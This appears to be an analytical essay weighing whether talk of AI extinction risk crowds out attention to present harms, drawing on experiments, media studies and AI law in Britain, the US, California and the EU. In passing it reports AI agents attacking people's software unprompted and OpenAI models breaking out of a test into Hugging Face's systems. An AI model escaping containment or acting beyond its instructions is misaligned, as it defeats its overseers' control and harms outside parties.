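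In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) replied that the critics "absurdly" assume people can't worry about two things at once. Both men have held senior posts at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Their reply is effective against that assumption, but *Nature*'s two reasons don't depend on it. Executives could dominate a debate even if everyone listening cared about every risk.

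Price and Connelly are more persuasive when they argue that the risks are connected. If algorithms that make people addicted to their devices are worsening a mental health crisis, for example, society will be less able to deal with any other threat.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives a fuller account of how distraction might work. Three of the four writers are academics in Montreal, and the fourth, Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google. They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a dramatic topic can dominate public debate. Regulators may then write rules for that topic which don't suit other problems. For example, restricting the open release of models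 might help prevent an AI from escaping control, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

Richards and colleagues object to making the risk of extinction a global priority, though they don't want research on it to stop. They compare it to the risk of an asteroid strike, which societies spend little on preventing because they have more pressing problems.

They assume that the total attention given to AI is fixed, but they also say that talk of rogue AI draws the attention of politicians and the public to AI safety. If a committee used to spend ten hours a year on AI, all on present harms, and now spends 30, half of them on extinction, present harms get 15 hours instead of ten. The extra time might come from farming or transport, which would crowd out those subjects but not the harms that critics of AI have in mind.

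Richards and colleagues also say that prioritising extinction risk may make it harder to deal with known risks, but that "the converse is not true". If the supply of attention were fixed, the converse would be true as well, because time spent on biased software could not be spent on superintelligence. Their asymmetry therefore requires that work on present harms also protects people from extinction, while work on extinction risk does little about present harms. They give reasons for the first claim, but undermine the second by saying that some research on existential risk, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI, is likely to bring immediate benefits.

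### The "finite pool of worry"

Psychologists have studied a similar idea, the "finite pool of worry", in which anxiety about one threat leaves less for others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* also sets out the opposite prediction, called affect generalisation, in which worry about one danger increases worry about others.

For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during the pandemic. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants rated climate change a bigger threat than Covid-19. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites other studies in which worry about the climate and online discussion of it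 fell during the pandemic. The review describes the evidence for a finite pool of worry as mixed.

We can't learn much from this about how people weigh two risks from the same technology. A person who reads that AI might kill everybody may trust AI less in general, and so worry more about letting it choose whom to hire, whereas a virus gives people no such reason to think differently about carbon dioxide.

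### The argument in premises

*Examining Popular Arguments* was written by seven researchers, mostly philosophers, led by Torben Swoboda.

 One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. Swoboda and colleagues turn what critics say in newspapers and blogs into a formal argument:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
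   - Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
   - Technology executives dominate the public debate on policy and argue for regulating themselves.
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Political leaders concentrate their proposals on AI that might exist later.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

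They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for this than talk of existential risk, since that success could have both attracted investors and alarmed people. Executives are prominent in the AI debate, but they have also dominated policy discussions in many other industries, usually by playing risks down.

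Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies prefer to talk about the future. In February 2024, they note, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the image feature offline. This is a weak example, because Pichai was responding to an embarrassment he could hardly ignore. It doesn't show what Google's lobbyists talk about when they can choose the subject. On the last effect, Swoboda and colleagues point to politicians who have acted on current problems such as deepfakes.

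They also reject the second premise, because attention isn't always zero-sum and concern about extinction may increase concern about other risks. But they accept there could be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present harms might want developers to remove biased and abusive material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this would achieve little.

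They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, partly because attention to immediate problems has held steady or grown. But it might have grown faster without the warnings. Their version of the argument also leaves out the step that Richards and colleagues rely on most, which is that a dramatic topic uses up people's limited attention. Someone could reject all four effects and still believe this.

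### Three experiments with headlines

An experiment can show what would have happened without a warning, because some participants never see it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

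Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people from Britain. Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology. Nobody could take part twice.

Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One group read five headlines about existential risks, each with a short introduction. The second read five about immediate risks, the third read five about benefits, and the control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

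Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines in points on each scale. *P* is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted figure accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, because with enough tests some results will look convincing by chance. Researchers usually want the adjusted figure below 0.05.

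| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | *P* | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
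| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.005 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Most ratings of immediate risks also rose slightly, though they should have fallen if people had a fixed amount of worry. The clearest rise, in Study 1, fits the idea that fear of one AI risk increases fear of others.

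Participants in Study 3 also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the website LessWrong, objects that the ratings show only that people think existential risks are less likely. The objection is fair because someone can worry more about a house fire than a parking fine while thinking the fire less likely.

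### The fall in Study 2

One result fits the distraction argument. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower than the control group did. The adjusted *P* of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the difference is too small to justify dismissing the result.

Study 3 gives a better reason for doubt, because it had more participants and found a rise of 0.11. The reported *P* of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.29 either way, so the true effect in Study 3 probably lay between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. A fall as large as 0.42 is therefore unlikely among those participants, but a small one is still possible.

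Study 3 didn't repeat Study 2 exactly, though. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American, and the headlines may have affected British and American participants differently. Each participant in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate risks, while those in Study 3 rated all the statements.

Even if the fall was real, it might not mean that people cared less. Someone who has just read about human extinction may give a deepfake scandal a 6 instead of a 7 because she has a new idea of what deserves a 10. The same headlines raised the rated likelihood of immediate risks in Study 2 by 0.36, though this result was much weaker after adjustment. If the control group had rated both likelihood and impact at 7, the product of the two would have fallen only from 49 to about 48.4. Ratings aren't probabilities, so this is a rough check.

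### What one set of headlines can't show

Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of reading five headlines once. People who read about extinction every week for three years might react differently, either because they become more anxious or because they stop paying attention.

The comparison with the control group also leaves out one way crowding out could happen. The experiment added existential headlines to whatever people already knew. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about deepfakes, so readers never learn about the deepfakes. To study that, researchers would compare people who read about existential risks with people who read about immediate risks, and the experiment included both groups. The same two groups could also help answer a question from a reader of the LessWrong essay, who asked whether concern about present harms reduces concern about extinction.

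Rating scales also let people give every risk a high score, whereas a government with £100 million to spend has to divide it between them. After reading about extinction, a participant might rate fraud as highly as before but, if asked to divide the money, give it £40 million instead of £60 million. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some rankings and asked about petitions and policies, but their main findings concern the three kinds of rating.

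Their article's title is therefore broader than the evidence. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. The experiments also took place two years before AI agents attacked real people's software without being told to. Warnings about losing control of AI may now sound less like science fiction to many readers and could affect them more.

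### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Before these experiments, people who argued about distraction had very little data. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on an informal analysis from late 2023, whose author worked in AI governance and felt closer to people worried about extinction than to their critics. The author looked at policy, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, and drew a comparison with environmentalism.

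The analysis of searches used a simple causal model:

interest in a topic = *a* × interest in existential risk + *b* × interest in AI generally + other influences.

The number *a* is the effect of interest in existential risk. Including general interest in AI matters because an event such as the release of GPT-4 can make people search for everything to do with AI. The author measured each kind of interest in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the figures usually vary.

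When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by an estimated 0.3. Searches for the linguist Emily Bender, a critic of the pause letter, rose by 0.4. For most topics, the estimated effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But searches for copyright fell by 0.3, and those for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, with a margin of error that just excluded zero. The fall in "AI ethics" is small, but it is more relevant because copyright covers far more than AI.

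The model gives the true effect only if the other influences on the two kinds of interest are independent of each other, which the author admitted was unrealistic. For instance, a television interview about both extinction and bias could lead people to search for both, without either concern having caused the other. The rise for Bender may also have occurred because journalists writing about extinction wanted to quote a critic, which would bring attention to her but not necessarily to the workers and artists she wanted to protect.

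The other figures also showed little sign of crowding out. Critics who focused on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much a year as its grant in 2021. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so this one may reflect priorities from before the warnings. The author did see some evidence of crowding out at the UK's AI Safety Summit, where three of the four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to existential risk.

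These findings make a sudden collapse of interest in present harms unlikely, but they can't rule out a slower shift. The author thought the argument about distraction was less important than the one about how big the risks are, because people who agreed on the risks would have little left to dispute. That is too optimistic, because two officials could agree on every probability and still need to know whether a speech about extinction would reduce support for a law against fraud.

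### What the news covers

Counting news stories is another way to look for crowding out. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied 12,385 articles that reported negative effects of AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 on 105 English-language news sites in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. A language model, GPT-4o, summarised the harms in each article and sorted them into seven categories. An article could fall into more than one.

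About 36 per cent of the articles covered social, economic or environmental harms such as job losses and inequality, and 33 per cent covered malicious use, including scams and propaganda. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 20 per cent, and the category "AI system safety, failures and limitations" in 19 per cent.

That last category includes AI that pursues its own goals, but also software that is unreliable or hard to explain. So if GPT-4o sorted the articles correctly, fewer than 19 per cent were about AI escaping control. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction could fall under malicious use, so the share about catastrophes of every kind could be higher. Still, extinction clearly didn't dominate the coverage on these news sites.

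The categories also group together articles about very different problems. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36 per cent of articles from right-leaning American outlets, compared with 20 per cent of American articles overall. Some of the right-leaning articles complained that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour. The total therefore doesn't show how much coverage racial discrimination received.

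Allaham and colleagues combined almost three years of articles, so their figures don't show whether coverage of present harms changed after the warnings of spring 2023. They also collected only the articles they could read for free, under a fifth of those they had identified. A test of crowding out would need to follow the same outlets week by week. It could check whether stories about discrimination were rarer in weeks with a prominent warning than in weeks with just as much interest in AI but no warning.

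### Which warnings make people act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk about extinction fails to grip the public, though its critics sometimes assume that it does. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least persuasive of four randomly chosen messages.

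Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Three messages are few for such a large subject, and wording can change the results a lot. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the whole score for mental health. The method also forces people to choose between messages, so those who found the others more persuasive may still have cared about extinction. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy, and they want the public to support measures against both catastrophic and everyday risks, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail.

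The test didn't measure crowding out, because nobody checked whether a message about extinction made the message about jobs less persuasive. But if talk of extinction persuades so few people, it is unlikely to use up much of the public's willingness to act. It could still do harm by diverting money from more persuasive messages. For example, a campaign that spends its whole budget on extinction might recruit 1,000 people when the same money spent on jobs would have recruited 3,000, some of whom might have gone on to support laws against other present harms.

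Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that concern can also spread from present harms to future ones. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 warnings. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when newspapers reported on a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time, and searches for "AI extinction" also rose, though far less. The researchers argue that laws prompted by such deaths, for example on safety testing or liability, could later help prevent catastrophes. They admit that politicians might settle for something smaller, such as age limits on chatbots.

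### From public worry to political influence

Warnings could also affect policy without changing public concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, says the Zurich experiments count against a simple version of the distraction argument about individuals, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites researchers who think influential groups can set an agenda that makes documented harms less visible. Ministers and foundation directors are a tiny part of the population, so they could change their priorities without noticeably affecting the average in a public survey.

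The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of AI hype, used to accept the distraction argument. In a response to the Zurich experiments, quoted in the LessWrong essay, he says he was wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He separates the argument's claim about individual opinions from its claim about the coalitions that try to influence policy, and thinks events have supported neither. In his view, campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

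The essay argues that, if anything, campaigns about present harms have weakened warnings about catastrophe. It says that American officials came to associate the word "safety" with campaigns against bias, which they disliked, and so became less willing to listen to warnings about extinction. It gives no figures for this, but if it is right, two groups of campaigners can weaken each other's influence in government while the public goes on worrying about both.

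## Whether long-term scenarios have displaced present harms in law and funding

Ministers and foundations can drop protections against present harms even while the public still cares about those harms, so laws and budgets need a separate check. This means establishing, for each decision, what protection existed or was proposed, what happened to it, and why.

If a law on hiring software was weakened, comparing it with rules on frontier AI can help show why. If fear of catastrophe displaced the hiring law, we would expect the frontier rules to have survived or expanded. If a new government disliked regulating AI in general, we would expect both to have been weakened. Lobbying can produce either pattern, because companies may oppose every rule or only those that cost them most, so we also need to know who asked for which changes.

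### Bletchley and the "visibility gap"

The UK government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Three of the four discussions of risk dealt with misuse, sudden advances in capability and loss of control. The fourth covered bias, crime, election disruption and global inequality. More than 100 organisations, including trade unions and digital-rights groups, complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most.

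Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, call this kind of mismatch a "visibility gap" between real-world consequences and speculative risks. They reviewed 167 papers on the risks and harms of large general-purpose models and sorted these risks and harms into 14 categories, at the level of individuals, society and the biosphere. A large share of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination. But they argue that the Bletchley summit and the G7's parallel Hiroshima process prioritized speculative catastrophes, after the extinction statement of May 2023 and the press coverage had made these prominent.

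Domínguez Hernández and colleagues categorized what researchers were writing about up to October 2023, but they didn't sort the summits' own documents into the same 14 categories. Those documents address present harms more than the argument suggests. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at Bletchley mentions human rights, fairness, bias and privacy as well as "catastrophic" harm, and the G7's code of conduct for AI developers lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks to address. Still, a mention in a declaration commits a government to very little, and the summit's timetable is better evidence of what its hosts cared about.

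The summit's agenda was narrow, but it is hard to find a protection that Britain gave up for it. In July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the government said it would leave AI to existing regulators instead of passing a new law, and it confirmed this in March 2023. People who wanted a British law on hiring software had therefore lost that argument before ministers began to talk about extinction. The Online Safety Act, which became law a few days before the summit, made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of someone without their consent.

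### An American order that covered both

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed two days before the summit, addressed both catastrophic risks and present harms. It required companies to tell the government about their safety tests if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also told federal agencies to deal with discrimination by software that screens tenants and job applicants, and the housing and labour departments published guidance on this in the spring of 2024. In a speech in London during the summit, Vice-President Kamala Harris asked whether losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm was not "existential" for the patient.

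They also ended together when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this the year before, on the grounds that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. A change of government, not a preoccupation with superintelligence, explains the revocation well.

In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to retain testing and human oversight for their own high-stakes uses of AI, but dropped earlier requirements that dealt specifically with discrimination. In June 2026 the administration used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. The federal government has therefore resumed policing frontier AI but not biased software, as critics of the superintelligence debate would expect.

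A simpler explanation than distraction is that the Trump administration openly objects to laws like Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination. Its December 2025 order against state AI laws singled out that law and claimed that it could force models to give false answers. Trump also signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, which makes it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent and requires websites to remove them. If worry about catastrophe had displaced the government's interest in present harms, support for that act should have weakened too.

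### California's two attempts

California's legislature considered both kinds of bill in the same weeks, which allows a closer comparison. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and answer in court for disasters such as mass casualties. AB 2930 would have required companies to check whether automated decision tools discriminated. In August 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, while AB 2930 died on the last night of the session, after amendments had narrowed it to employment.

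SB 1047, the bill about catastrophe, seems to have made little difference to this outcome, although it looks like crowding out. Legislators had already rejected a very similar bill on automated decisions, AB 331, in May 2023, nine months before SB 1047 was introduced. Business groups opposed both bills on automated decisions.

Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed SB 1047, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them for critical decisions or with sensitive data. His objection is close to the critics' argument. That same month he signed 17 other bills on generative AI, several of them about deepfakes, so the year's long fight over catastrophic risk did not prevent legislation on other subjects.

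A year later Newsom made the opposite choices. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law on frontier AI that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss people.

The bills' costs explain Newsom's decisions better than their subjects do. SB 53's main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million, some of which already published the kind of safety plans it requires, and Anthropic endorsed it. SB 7 would have affected employers across the state, and Newsom called its restrictions too broad. On the day he vetoed it, he signed a law on companion chatbots. The state civil rights regulator's rules on discrimination by hiring software had taken effect on 1 October, so California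 workers gained some protection that autumn, though less than the legislature had voted for.

### What the other states passed

State legislatures have mostly legislated about present harms. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states had adopted in 2025. By the end of that year the totals by subject looked roughly like this:

| Subject | States with a law by the end of 2025 |
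|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | More than 40 |
| Deepfakes in election campaigns | 28 |
| Companion or mental-health chatbots | About half a dozen |
| AI in hiring | A handful, including Illinois and Colorado |
| Catastrophic risk from frontier models | 2 (California and New York) |

These counts show what legislators had time for, but not how much protection people got. One law covering every employer in Illinois may affect more people than ten laws on campaign videos. Laws can also become weaker after they pass, as Colorado's did in May 2026.

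Even so, neither the table nor the politics of early 2026 fits the claim that concern about catastrophe has taken over the agenda. After new coding tools had convinced many people in San Francisco that AGI had arrived, City Journal found legislators elsewhere busy with electricity bills and land. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, called for a moratorium on new data centres, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted to let local communities veto them. The magazine belongs to a free-market think tank and dislikes this movement, so it had no reason to exaggerate the influence of campaigners against present harms.

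### Britain's institute drops bias

The best evidence of displacement comes from a single British organisation, the AI Safety Institute. The UK government set it up in November 2023 and planned for it to study biased output and systemic discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities and loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

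In this case, a government announced that it would keep its work on severe risks and give up its work on bias, a documented harm. The new remit still covers other present harms. It came with a team, run jointly with the interior ministry, to study how criminals use AI for fraud and child sexual abuse.

The timing suggests American influence. Three days before the announcement, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice-President JD Vance had warned against excessive regulation. The United States also removed the word "safety" from the name of its own institute that June. British ministers didn't say that they were following the Trump administration, so this is an inference, but bias was the subject on which the two governments would have clashed.

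The practical loss was also limited, because the institute only does research and has no power over employers. The Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025 changed more for job applicants. It lets companies make more kinds of important decisions by software alone, as long as people can ask for a human to review them. Ministers defended the act as a way to help the economy grow. In July 2024 they had also announced a plan for a law on the most powerful models, which people worried about catastrophe wanted, but they had produced no bill by the end of 2025.

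### The EU's uneven timetable

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed test because it covers both kinds of risk and has separate dates for each. It sets duties for general-purpose models, extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", and stricter duties for "high-risk" uses of AI. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses that are not part of a regulated product. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed some of the dates.

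| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that a chatbot is AI; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI for making sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
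| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By contrast, a company that sells software for rejecting job applicants has 16 more months before the Act's high-risk duties apply to it.

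For some products the wait will be much longer. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which collects the official reasons for the amendments, a type of system already on the market when the rules begin to apply can stay there without meeting them until its maker changes the design significantly. Suppose a company sells its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027. It could sell a thousand more copies in 2028 without complying, while a competitor that launched an identical program in January 2028 would have to comply. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterward. Employment discrimination laws still apply to both companies, but a rejected applicant has to notice the discrimination before she can use them.

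The contrast is less stark than critics might expect. The rules that started on time also deal with present harms. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the duties for general-purpose models include a copyright policy and a detailed public summary of the training content, which is close to what Gebru and her colleagues demanded in their reply to the pause letter. Providers of the most advanced models must address threats to fundamental rights as well as cyberattacks and loss of control. The amending law delayed parts of the Act but also extended it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the law rolled back nothing already in force and raised the number of banned practices from eight to ten.

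The EU's powers over frontier models may also be weaker in practice than they are in law. The unit that evaluates these models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

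### Why the hiring rules slipped

The Act's drafting history is evidence that long-term scenarios did not displace present harms. The Commission's 2021 proposal focused on risky uses of AI. The member states and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), while keeping the high-risk rules.

Officially, the EU postponed the rules because nobody was ready for them. Companies can show that they comply with the high-risk rules by following technical standards, which the Commission requested from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023. European Parliament Research records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. National governments were also late. All member states had to give the Commission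 a contact point for enforcement by August 2025, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

General-purpose models have no such standards either, and the Commission hasn't asked for any. Instead, it had experts write a voluntary code of practice between September 2024 and July 2025. A critic could reasonably ask why the Commission didn't arrange a similarly quick substitute for hiring systems. If it assigned its best people to the code because of warnings about catastrophe, those warnings would have crowded out present harms through an ordinary staffing decision.

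That is possible, but nobody has shown that work on the code delayed the standards. The standards bodies are separate organisations, and their own committees started work more than a year before anyone began drafting the code. A code for a few dozen model developers, enforced by one office in Brussels, is also easier to finish than standards for everything from exam software to border control, enforced by authorities in 27 countries. Staff records from the Commission's AI Office would help show whether the code caused any of the delay.

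Campaigners against corporate lobbying offer another explanation. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposal with technology companies' requests. DigitalEurope, a trade association, had asked that the high-risk rules not apply until at least 12 months after the standards came out. Meta wanted the whole Act paused. The industry's yearly spending on lobbying in Brussels had risen by a third in two years, from €113 million to €151 million.

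A match between a request and a law doesn't prove that one caused the other, since the standards were late and an official could have reached the same conclusion independently. The Commission's change of mind is more suggestive. In July 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year delay. The next day a Commission spokesman replied that there was "no stop the clock, there is no grace period, there is no pause" (IAPP, *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*). The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November. In those four months the standards bodies had missed their second deadline, but the companies and the American government had also kept up the pressure.

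*EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) reports that the proposal was part of a larger package that would also loosen the EU's privacy law, and that the EU had already weakened some environmental laws under pressure from business and Washington. Neither late AI standards nor fear of superintelligence can explain the changes to privacy and environmental law. A general drive to cut costs for business explains all three changes, and the missing standards made it easy to extend that drive to the AI Act.

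Both sides expect the dispute over the Act to continue. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay has only given the EU more time. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl fear that companies will use the delay to press for weaker rules. The Parliament approved the changes in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, more than a quarter of the members who took part (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

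### Whether the two agendas have the same opponents

One reply to the visibility-gap argument is that people who campaign on present harms and people who campaign on catastrophe usually lose to the same opponents. If so, the two groups would gain more by working together than by competing for attention.

The European record supports this reply well. The company heads who wrote to the Commission in July 2025 wanted to pause the rules for general-purpose models as well as those for high-risk uses. The Commission offered to pause only the high-risk rules. According to Al Jazeera's *EU moves to ease AI, privacy rules* (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Apple and Meta, was disappointed that the proposal had not raised the threshold of computing power above which a model counts as a systemic risk. A higher threshold would exempt more models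 from the rules about catastrophe. The American government lobbied against the code of practice for general-purpose models, as Verdict's *EU AI Act delays* (2025) describes.

In the United States, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, removing rules on both long-term risks and present harms. The ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have blocked both kinds of rule. In March 2025, the federal standards agency deleted "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of its outside research partners, which suggests that officials saw little difference between the two.

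But the overlap is partial. Employers, banks and insurers resist rules on automated decisions even though they have no frontier models to protect. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which are quick to blame technology companies, conclude that insurers did the most to bring about the proposal to relax EU privacy law on such decisions. Anthropic, meanwhile, supported SB 53, which regulates its own models.

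Campaigns on catastrophic risk and on present harms can also compete when they face the same opponent. Suppose an industry association faces one bill on frontier AI that would cost its members $10 million and another on hiring software that would cost them $500 million. It might accept the first in return for the defeat of the second, and legislators could then tell voters that they had regulated AI. The frontier AI bill would have been the cheaper concession, even though its campaigners hadn't distracted anyone from present harms. California's decisions in the autumn of 2025 would look much the same to outsiders with or without such a bargain.

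The more consistent pattern is that lawmakers acted on some present harms more than others. Britain, the United States and the EU all added legal protections against sexual deepfakes, while rules on automated decisions about jobs and credit stalled, shrank or were delayed in all three. If concern about superintelligence had crowded out present harms, legislators should have had less time for both kinds of rule. The size of the opposition explains the difference much better, since hardly any company will defend tools that make fake nude images of strangers, while thousands want to keep using software to sort job applications.

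### Where the money goes

Grants should show displacement more directly, because money a foundation spends on one cause can't go to another. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million for public-interest AI work on subjects such as democracy and workers' rights. In October 2025 ten foundations, including several of the same ones, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme.

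In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving that November), the best-known funder of work on catastrophic risk, offered about $40 million in a single call for research on technical AI safety. The British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and in July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control.

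These figures don't show whether present harms or long-term risks receive more money. Humanity AI's $100 million a year is a pledge that covers education, culture, democracy, work and security. Open Philanthropy's $40 million was for a single call for proposals in one field, on top of its other grants. The two categories also overlap, since a method for detecting when a model deceives its users could count as work on either.

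Public spending is even harder to compare. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, has a budget of about $455 million a year. That is far more than any government gives an AI safety institute, but only a small part of it, whose size is unpublished, concerns software. Spending on that part could easily fall unnoticed, whereas governments publicly announce new institutes for frontier AI.

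Knowing whether the same funders moved money from present harms to extinction research would tell us more than the totals. The large foundations that pay for work on present harms promised more after the warnings of 2023 than they had before. Most of them had never been major donors to extinction research, so the two fields rely largely on different funders. The foundations might have given still more without the warnings, but there is no sign that they moved money away from present harms.

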